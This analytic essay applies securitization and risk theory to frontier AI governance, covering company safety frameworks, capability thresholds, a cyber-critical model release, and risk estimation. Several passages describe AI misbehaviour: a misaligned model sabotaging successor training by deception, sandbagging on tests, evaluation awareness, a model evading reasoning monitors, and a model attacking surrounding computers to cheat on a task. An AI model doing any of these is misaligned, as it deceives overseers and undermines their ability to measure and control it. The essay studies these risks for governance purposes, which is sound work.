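Scholars can widen the concept of securitization to include risk, or they can keep the two concepts separate and accept that many policies combine them. Rens van Munster takes the wider view and treats risk management as one way states securitize. He and Aradau write that securitization works through techniques for managing possible future dangers. The later phrase "risk-based securitization", which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply to AI, belongs to the same approach. Corry and Wæver keep the concepts separate.

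Oels offers a way to defend separate concepts even when every real case mixes them. She distinguishes several modes of power, following Michel Foucault and later scholars. A government can forbid an act by law and punish offenders, or watch individuals and correct their behaviour. It can use statistics to keep a harm at a tolerable level across a population, or prepare people for shocks that it cannot predict. These are ideal types, simplified models that nobody expects to find in pure form. Foucault insisted that a new mode does not abolish the older ones, which governments rearrange and put to new uses. Britain after 2001 both imprisoned suspects and screened all passengers, and distinguishing the two measures is still useful.

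The choice of label affects what researchers find. Corry's objection to a wider definition of securitization also applies to AI. Under such a definition, researchers would almost automatically conclude that AI had been securitized, whether a company was running its yearly tests or a president was seizing a data centre by decree.

The distinction also affects what critics recommend. Critics in the Copenhagen School's tradition usually recommend desecuritization, which for an emergency decree means restoring normal rules. For a programme of safety margins, it could mean letting safety compete with profit and convenience on equal terms, so a critic who only wanted less secrecy might end up arguing for smaller margins. The security label also has its own drawbacks. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013) raises the concern that linking the climate to security could help justify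 larger military budgets while leaving the root causes unaddressed.

Van Munster's side also has a good argument. "Risk management" sounds harmless, and a government that detains people indefinitely would welcome scholars describing its policy that way. Oels similarly argues that even the term "human security", the idea that policy should protect people and not only states, can legitimize military intervention. Separate concepts work better for studying AI because they let a researcher notice when a policy changes from one logic to the other. But they are safe to use only if the researcher also checks how the policy affects people.

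### Five diagnostic questions

The following questions are a working tool. Each comes from one of the disputes above, but none of these scholars proposed them as a test.

1. **Is the source of harm an enemy or a set of conditions?** An enemy suggests securitization, and conditions suggest riskification. The answer should come from what speakers say, since the same danger usually has both.
2. **Do speakers treat the harm as imminent or as possible?** Imminent harm suggests securitization. The answer needs a date, because speakers change their claims, as Blair did.
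3. **Does the measure suspend normal rules?** If an official breaks a rule that would usually bind the office, the measure is exceptional, even if the official calls it precaution.
4. **Is the aim to eliminate the danger or to keep it within a tolerated level?** Riskification leaves some residual risk. A demand for zero risk is closer to the logic of war.
5. **Do the measures have an end?** Emergency measures are supposed to end with the emergency, while riskification produces lasting programmes. Indefinite detention shows that a suspension of normal rules can last too, so a missing end date means little unless normal rules still apply.

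The answers need not agree. The first two concern the description of the danger and the other three concern the response, and Clapton, as well as Methmann and Rothe, found that description and response can diverge.

A parliament could impose an indefinite ban as a precaution, forbidding anyone to train AI models above a certain size until developers can show that people would stay in control of them. Ministers could admit that they cannot estimate the chance of disaster, but argue that they should not wait for certainty when the damage would be irreversible.

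The harm here would come from conditions such as unreliable training methods and weak tests, and ministers describe it as possible. Both points suggest riskification. Normal rules also remain in force, since parliament passed the ban by an ordinary vote, developers can challenge it in court, and a later parliament can repeal it. The ban's severity does not make it exceptional, because many countries permanently forbid the sale of asbestos without a state of emergency.

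The proof that developers must supply determines whether the ban aims to eliminate risk. If they must show that the yearly chance of losing control is below a published limit, the ban enforces a risk threshold and accepts some residual risk. The missing end date then fits riskification, because the ban lasts only as long as the conditions do. If they must show that disaster is impossible, no evidence could satisfy the law, and the missing end date makes the ban permanent in practice. In that case, parliament has adopted the zero-risk precaution that Aradau and van Munster found in counter-terrorism.

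On balance, the ban with a published limit is a strict form of riskification. The ban that demands impossible proof describes AI as a risk but treats it almost like a military attack. Either version would move closer to securitization if the president imposed it by emergency decree, named a rival country's laboratory as the danger, and claimed that the laboratory was weeks from success. Developers at home would face the same prohibition on training large models, but the stated danger would now be imminent harm from an enemy, and the president would have suspended normal rules to stop it.

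## How do AI companies' safety frameworks turn a danger into a managed risk?

A parliament could forbid training that exceeds a published risk limit, and companies can adopt such limits voluntarily. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

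The word "intolerable" implies that some risk is tolerable, so the commitments allow for residual risk, as riskification does. But each company could choose its own thresholds, and the commitments were not legally binding.

Anthropic had published a safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, so the summit spread an existing practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document about its legal duties, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

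### Choosing the dangers

OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

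The demand that a danger be measurable matches Corry's idea of a governance object and affects which dangers OpenAI covers. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It also removed persuasion, which it said needed solutions at the level of society. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in 2025. A company can therefore drop a danger from its framework because the danger is hard to measure or more than one company can address, even if it is no less serious than before.

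Anthropic still uses some of the language of securitization to describe the dangers it chooses to cover. In a footnote, it defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A minister could use the same words to ask for emergency powers, but Anthropic uses them to decide what its tests and reports should cover. Climate politics also combined apocalyptic language with routine management.

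### Describing how the harm could happen

A threat model describes how an AI system could contribute to a particular harm. It consists mostly of the conditions that would make the harm possible, rather than specific adversaries. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides an attacker's work into five stages, from the first idea to release, and tests how much a model would help at each. Anthropic describes attackers by their resources, without naming a particular terrorist group or hostile state. One of its threat models concerns people with an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates.

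A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, is the nearest thing to an enemy in these documents because the model itself would directly cause the harm. Anthropic considers whether such a model could use deception to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model that helps train its successor could tamper with the training or with the evidence about the successor's safety.

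Anthropic nevertheless proposes to manage the conditions that would let sabotage succeed. Developers can limit the model's access, review the code it writes and monitor its behaviour. Corry associated securitization with outsiders nobody can govern, but this model works inside the company, which can retrain it or switch it off. A developer that lost confidence in those controls would have good reason to describe the model as an enemy.

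### Setting thresholds

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table below compares the thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
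| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to people with basic relevant training |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the making of a biological threat without human help |
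| Cyberattacks | No threshold in its main list | High: removes obstacles to attacks on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research |
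| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make grave sabotage plausible | No threshold of its own, but under study |

Thresholds are easiest to apply when they describe a task that testers can set. A threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply because the danger is a change in the speed of a whole field. Anthropic defines doubling the pace as making two normal years of progress in one. If the computing power used for training and the efficiency of developers' methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A company would therefore have to achieve an 81-fold gain in a single year to double the pace, and doubling its researchers' productivity might not be enough.

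In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this part of the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research while other factors slowed it by as much. The company wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and it acknowledged that the threshold had proven difficult to define in practice. But AI systems could be doing much of the research before overall progress sped up. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical has a similar problem. It requires models to improve five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, so the acceleration would be well under way by the time the test was met. OpenAI's other test, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, could give an earlier warning.

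A safety margin is meant to prevent such late warnings. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, meant to give warning while a model was still well below a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed figure with a general requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. It did so because the science of testing could not support a precise buffer, although uncertainty is normally a reason for a wider margin. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer at all. Anthropic's reason for dropping the number was honest, but outsiders now find it harder to tell whether a margin exists or has shrunk.

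### Testing the model

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow these with expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, or with studies in a real laboratory. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could obtain. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

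OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, considers test scores along with other evidence, such as weaknesses in the tests, so a high score does not automatically determine the company's decision. This protects the company from acting on a faulty test, but it makes its decisions harder for outsiders to predict.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. In case its assessment was wrong, it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for its most capable models.

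The dangers of frontier models are also especially hard to govern as risks because the models may interfere with how those dangers are measured. A model, unlike a bridge, may perform differently when someone is testing it. OpenAI's answer to sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a safety test, is to find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Anthropic warns that future AI systems may do much of the research behind its risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence.

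### Safeguards, residual risk and release

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for a misaligned model. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the programs that block dangerous conversations.

Nearly all the safeguards act on the model, and the companies promise much less to help society withstand the harm. OpenAI says it will contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical threshold in biology. Anthropic plans to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to attacks with novel weapons. These promises are useful, but no developer can build a country's disease surveillance system.

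The language of threats is strongest in the plans to protect model weights. For its more demanding thresholds, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic would base the exact standard on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, which for automated research could include leading states. The resulting measures include secrecy and limits on what employees can see, as in a military programme. But companies routinely protect trade secrets in this way, so the secrecy does not break normal rules.

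The developer then judges the residual risk. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, praised the 2025 version's clearer structure but objected that its sections on safeguards did not specify a level of assurance, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The earlier version had a simpler rule, under which OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025).

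Anthropic's policy also requires Risk Reports every three to six months, which must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. In Corry's scheme, such trade-offs belong to politicization, or ordinary politics. Precaution could still prevail if Anthropic demanded very large benefits before accepting a small chance of catastrophe, but the policy does not set how much weight to give risks and benefits.

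At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the added risk small, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission. Outside reviewers may criticize Anthropic's reasoning, but they cannot stop a release.

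### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and introduced monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning. This response was precautionary, since OpenAI accepted delay because of a capability it had not confirmed.

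Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

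For Critical, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but did not do so in time. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework and would revise the framework. It paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a security incident involving other models, but continued some work on Astra under stricter controls.

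Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how the rule is read. A strict reader would say that development should have stopped completely until OpenAI had published a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the rule applied only once it had confirmed the capability, that by then it had specified the necessary controls, and that the framework does not require it to publish the standard first. Either way, OpenAI wrote the standard and judged for itself whether it had met it, and it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release only 25 days after its first announcement.

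OpenAI made Astra broadly available on 3 September but restricted its advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers and later to approved defenders. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also relied on separate monitoring and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. It warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

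OpenAI also tested whether the model would cheat on a difficult task by attacking the surrounding computers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement in that setting. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI therefore released Astra with a known weakness in one of its main safeguards, and relied on the model's better behaviour and other protections to compensate.

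When the model crossed the top threshold, OpenAI delayed it, added safeguards and set tiers of access, but still brought it to market. OpenAI had never said in its framework that crossing the threshold would prevent a release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in early November the company released a second Critical model, built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI had come to treat Critical as a level at which it sells models under special conditions.

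OpenAI's response is an example of riskification because the company named no enemy, suspended no normal rules and accepted some residual risk. A sceptic could say that, within a month, the threshold went from a reason to stop to a set of conditions for going ahead. A supporter could reply that safeguards exist so that defenders can benefit from a dangerous capability, and that Astra's delay shows the threshold constrained the company. The rating did change what OpenAI did. It is less certain how much protection the changes provided, because most of the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

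OpenAI does not appear to have issued the promised revision by mid-November 2026, so the April 2025 text seems to have remained its formal framework. The company's practice had nevertheless changed considerably. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new practices, including a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

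### Claude Opus 5.5 and a threshold not reached

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. Reaching CB-1 triggers an established set of protections called ASL-3, including programs that block dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users and tighter security for the model's weights.

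CB-2 requires a harder comparison. Anthropic would have to decide whether the model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists and allow a well-funded team to complete a new weapon. Nobody can test this by letting a team try. Anthropic also revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, four months before it released the model, to match the danger more closely. Such a revision may improve a threshold, but it makes decisions about successive models harder to compare.

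If Anthropic had found that Opus 5.5 had reached the CB-2 threshold, it would have been committed only to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, studying the most worrying routes to an attack and advising policymakers. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry do much more, including making a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model, but it does not promise to meet that recommendation on its own. OpenAI's rule for a Critical biological model, by contrast, is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, although the Astra case showed how quickly a company can decide that it has done so.

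### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic ended that unconditional promise with version 3.0 in February 2026, and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

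Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace of development and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

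Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay in two situations, both limited to models that have reached the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good. In other circumstances, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing and remains free to do so.

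Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could weaken standards together over time. Each could truthfully say that its own model added little to the existing danger, while the total danger grew. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the public safety goals in the new policy are not hard commitments either, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

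Anthropic's argument is strongest when a competitor is close behind and would ignore a pause. It is weaker when a pause might persuade others to follow or give regulators time to act. The company deciding whether to pause also has a commercial interest in the decision. To guard against self-serving judgement, Anthropic requires its reports to state when a model's absolute risk is high, even if the added risk is small.

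OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, which lets the company relax its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its promise in anticipation of other developers' actions.

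In Corry's terms, the old promise came closer to an absolute safety limit, and the new one makes caution depend partly on competition and benefits. The change also shows a limit of riskification by a single company. Anthropic can alter conditions inside its own laboratory, but the conditions that worry it most include what other laboratories do. It would prefer that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, perhaps through national regulation.

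### What twelve frameworks leave out

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, examined the frameworks of twelve companies before Anthropic made this change. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

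Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. A company that adopted every best practice found in the group would have scored 75% on governance and 54% overall. At least one company had already made each of these stronger commitments, so the low scores cannot be explained only by an impossible standard.

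Most of the twelve companies had no executive dedicated to risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Most also scored near zero for looking for dangers outside their chosen categories. Frameworks that begin with a list of dangers naturally have this weakness, because a test for biological weapons will not reveal a harm that nobody thought to list. Measures against loss of control were often plans for research, and many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause.

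The scores measure written commitments, so a company could do more or less than it promises. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present more than how good they were. One of them, Siméon Campos, had helped design the standard they applied. Other experts might weight the criteria differently, but they can check the scores against the published quotations.

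All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An outsider could therefore learn which capabilities worried a company but not what chance of disaster it would accept.

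## Can the risk be estimated, and who decides how much is acceptable?

A company needs a risk threshold to say what chance of disaster it would accept. The threshold combines an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is with a tolerance, the amount of that harm people are prepared to live with. No experiment can determine the tolerance, though better evidence can improve the estimate. For example, an engineer may calculate that a dam has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing each year. Whether the families in the valley below should accept that chance depends on what they gain from the dam, what a stronger one would cost, and who is entitled to decide for them.

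### Why companies rely on capability thresholds

An early paper on the problem, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), compared AI companies' capability thresholds with the limits regulators use elsewhere. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

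AI companies mostly use capability thresholds because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the harm that would follow its release. Harm is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, and the necessary knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers.

However, a capability threshold may be set at the wrong level without anyone noticing. A company could be strict about cyberattacks but lax about biological weapons, because thresholds like "helps a novice" and "finds unknown flaws" are not measured in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. Koessler and colleagues also observed that companies tended to focus more on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example when existing defences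 would stop most attacks.

Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Fixing the tolerance in advance makes it harder for a company to see a result and then declare it acceptable. It also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggested that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. Established practice also sets the criteria first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the danger, and finds that emerging practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management.

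Even a numerical limit means little unless we know which risks it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If an AI company kept splitting misuse into new categories and gave each one the same limit, it would raise the total risk it allowed without changing any individual limit.

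### A worked example

Suppose that 200 groups a year try to make and release a biological weapon, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of at least one success is then about 200 times one in a million, or 2 in 10,000. Suppose also that society will tolerate a new AI model only if it adds at most 1 in 10,000 to that yearly chance. All three inputs are invented. The fourth input is a multiplier, the factor by which the model changes an attacker's chance of success, and there is at least some experimental evidence for it.

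*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The five tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

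The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial was weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned it assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and later calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

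Other results favoured AI. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The table below applies these figures to the invented attackers.

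| Multiplier | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Added by the model | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1.48 in 10,000 | −0.52 in 10,000 | Within |
| 1.4 | 2.8 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | Within |
| 2.62 | 5.24 in 10,000 | 3.24 in 10,000 | Over |

The trial measured success on separate laboratory tasks rather than in an attack, so the table does not estimate real danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to join the steps into one project. If an attack had five steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall multiplier would be about 5.4, and the model would add 8.8 in 10,000. The trial does not support so large a gain, since the AI group completed the central sequence slightly less often. Still, assuming that gains multiply across steps would change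 the verdict, and the trial could not test that assumption.

The trial is also old by the field's standards. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, because newer models make fewer mistakes and people are learning to use them better. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic treats as able to give significant help with known weapons, came out more than a year after the trial ended. Results on computer-based biology tasks can differ greatly from results in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text can.

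The invented inputs affect the result even more than the measured one. If each attacker's baseline chance were one in 100,000, the middle estimate would be eight times the limit. If it were one in ten million, even the highest multiplier would add only about 0.3 in 10,000. A company could therefore commission an excellent trial and still get the result it wanted by choosing a convenient baseline.

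### What precaution adds

In the example, the best estimate is within the limit, but the top of the range is more than three times the limit. A company that goes by best estimates would release the model. One way to apply the Rio version of the precautionary principle is to require the top of the range to be within the limit instead, which creates a safety margin.

The company would then need safeguards that removed about 70% of the added risk, cutting it from 3.24 in 10,000 to 0.97. It could also pay for a larger trial. If better evidence brought the top of the multiplier's range below 1.5, the model would be within the limit and the company could drop the extra safeguards. Rio's kind of precaution allows safeguards to be relaxed when the evidence improves, unlike the zero-risk kind behind the Belmarsh detentions.

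A precautionary approach treats releasing a dangerous model as a worse mistake than holding back a safe one, because a company can release a model later but cannot undo an epidemic that its model helped cause. But delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner. Koessler and colleagues say that anyone who sets a risk threshold must make value judgements, including how much weight to give each mistake.

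It is also unclear how high a multiplier officials should guard against. A 95% range leaves a small chance that the true multiplier is above 2.62, and a more cautious official could insist on a 99% range. Officials can calculate both ranges statistically, but they have to use judgment to choose between them, and that choice is part of deciding how much risk to tolerate.

### Building a better estimate

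*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how such calculations might become trustworthy. In the paper, a risk model traces a path from an AI system's abilities to actual harm and puts numbers on each stage. One method estimates how often attackers try, how likely they are to get through each step, and how much damage a successful attack would do. The baseline numbers come from past incidents where they exist. Experts then judge how far a given test score should change each number, and a computer runs the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that can show, for example, that an intruder must enter a computer system before stealing anything from it.

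Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although they rarely are. An AI model that writes effective malware is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links quickly becomes laborious, since a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider, and each link needs its own estimate.

A harder problem is that nobody can check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and the missing evidence could come only from a disaster. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by comparing one of its assumptions with a trial like the one in Massachusetts. Such checks would catch some errors, but they would not reveal a route to disaster that the modellers had left out.

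Because any risk model covers only some of those routes, many current estimates are lower bounds. A precautionary approach needs a credible upper bound to compare with the limit. The same risk models may still be good enough for choosing safeguards. Two teams could disagree widely about the yearly damage from cyberattacks and still agree that faster software repairs would prevent more of it than stricter identity checks. Risk modelling is therefore more useful at present for deciding which conditions to change than for certifying that an AI model is safe enough.

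Tests of the AI systems themselves have similar limits. Participants in the workshop worried about saturation, which occurs when a model's score on a test is so high that it can hardly rise. If the longest task in a test takes a skilled person a day, a perfect score doesn't show whether the model could manage a month-long project, which a serious attack might require. Astra's 100% on one of OpenAI's cyber tests therefore could not show how far the model's ability went.

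They also raised evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability might sandbag, or it might follow rules during the test that it would break in ordinary use. Larger samples reduce random error, but they would not remove this bias if the model recognised the test every time.

### What 272 experts believe

Where measurements are missing, researchers often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each danger they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years,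 from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

The experts considered one future in which governments and companies carried on as they were and another in which they took practical, cost-effective measures. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 dangers at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first future. Five remained above 10% in the second, and none fell below 5%. The table shows four of the dangers they rated most severe.

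| Danger | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, existing practice | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unequal benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are expert opinion and may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but their definition was much stricter and could require 800 million deaths. The Delphi definition would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody.

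Even a large correction might not make the risk tolerable by the standards of other industries. A 12% chance over five years, spread evenly, is about 2.5% a year. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Even if the experts' figure were 10,000 times too high, the actual risk would still exceed the most lenient limit, unless nearly all of it came from financial losses or other harm without deaths. Saeri and colleagues conclude that many systems of risk governance would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

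A company cannot use the survey to decide whether to release a particular model, because the experts judged whole categories of danger and not the risk that one product adds. The survey is better evidence that specialists think these dangers can be governed. They expected ordinary measures to cut the most severe risks by roughly 40% or more, which is the hope behind riskification, but they also expected a great deal of risk to remain.

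### Dangers that may defeat calculation

Downer (2025), in *Regimes of Fractured Objectivity*, makes Ulrich Beck's doubt about uninsurable catastrophes more precise. Using the nuclear reactor as his main case, he argues that modern regulation depends on the useful fiction that experts can establish a technology's safety as an objective fact. For most technologies the fiction does little damage, because the uncertainties are small enough to manage. It breaks down when a failure would be catastrophic and there is too little experience to test the calculations, so that small modelling choices dominate the result.

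Even if the invented attackers never succeeded, statisticians would need about three million failed attempts to be 95% confident that each attempt's chance of success was below one in a million. At 200 attempts a year, that would take 15,000 years. Any claim to know such a figure must therefore come from a model of how attacks work, and nobody can fully check that model.

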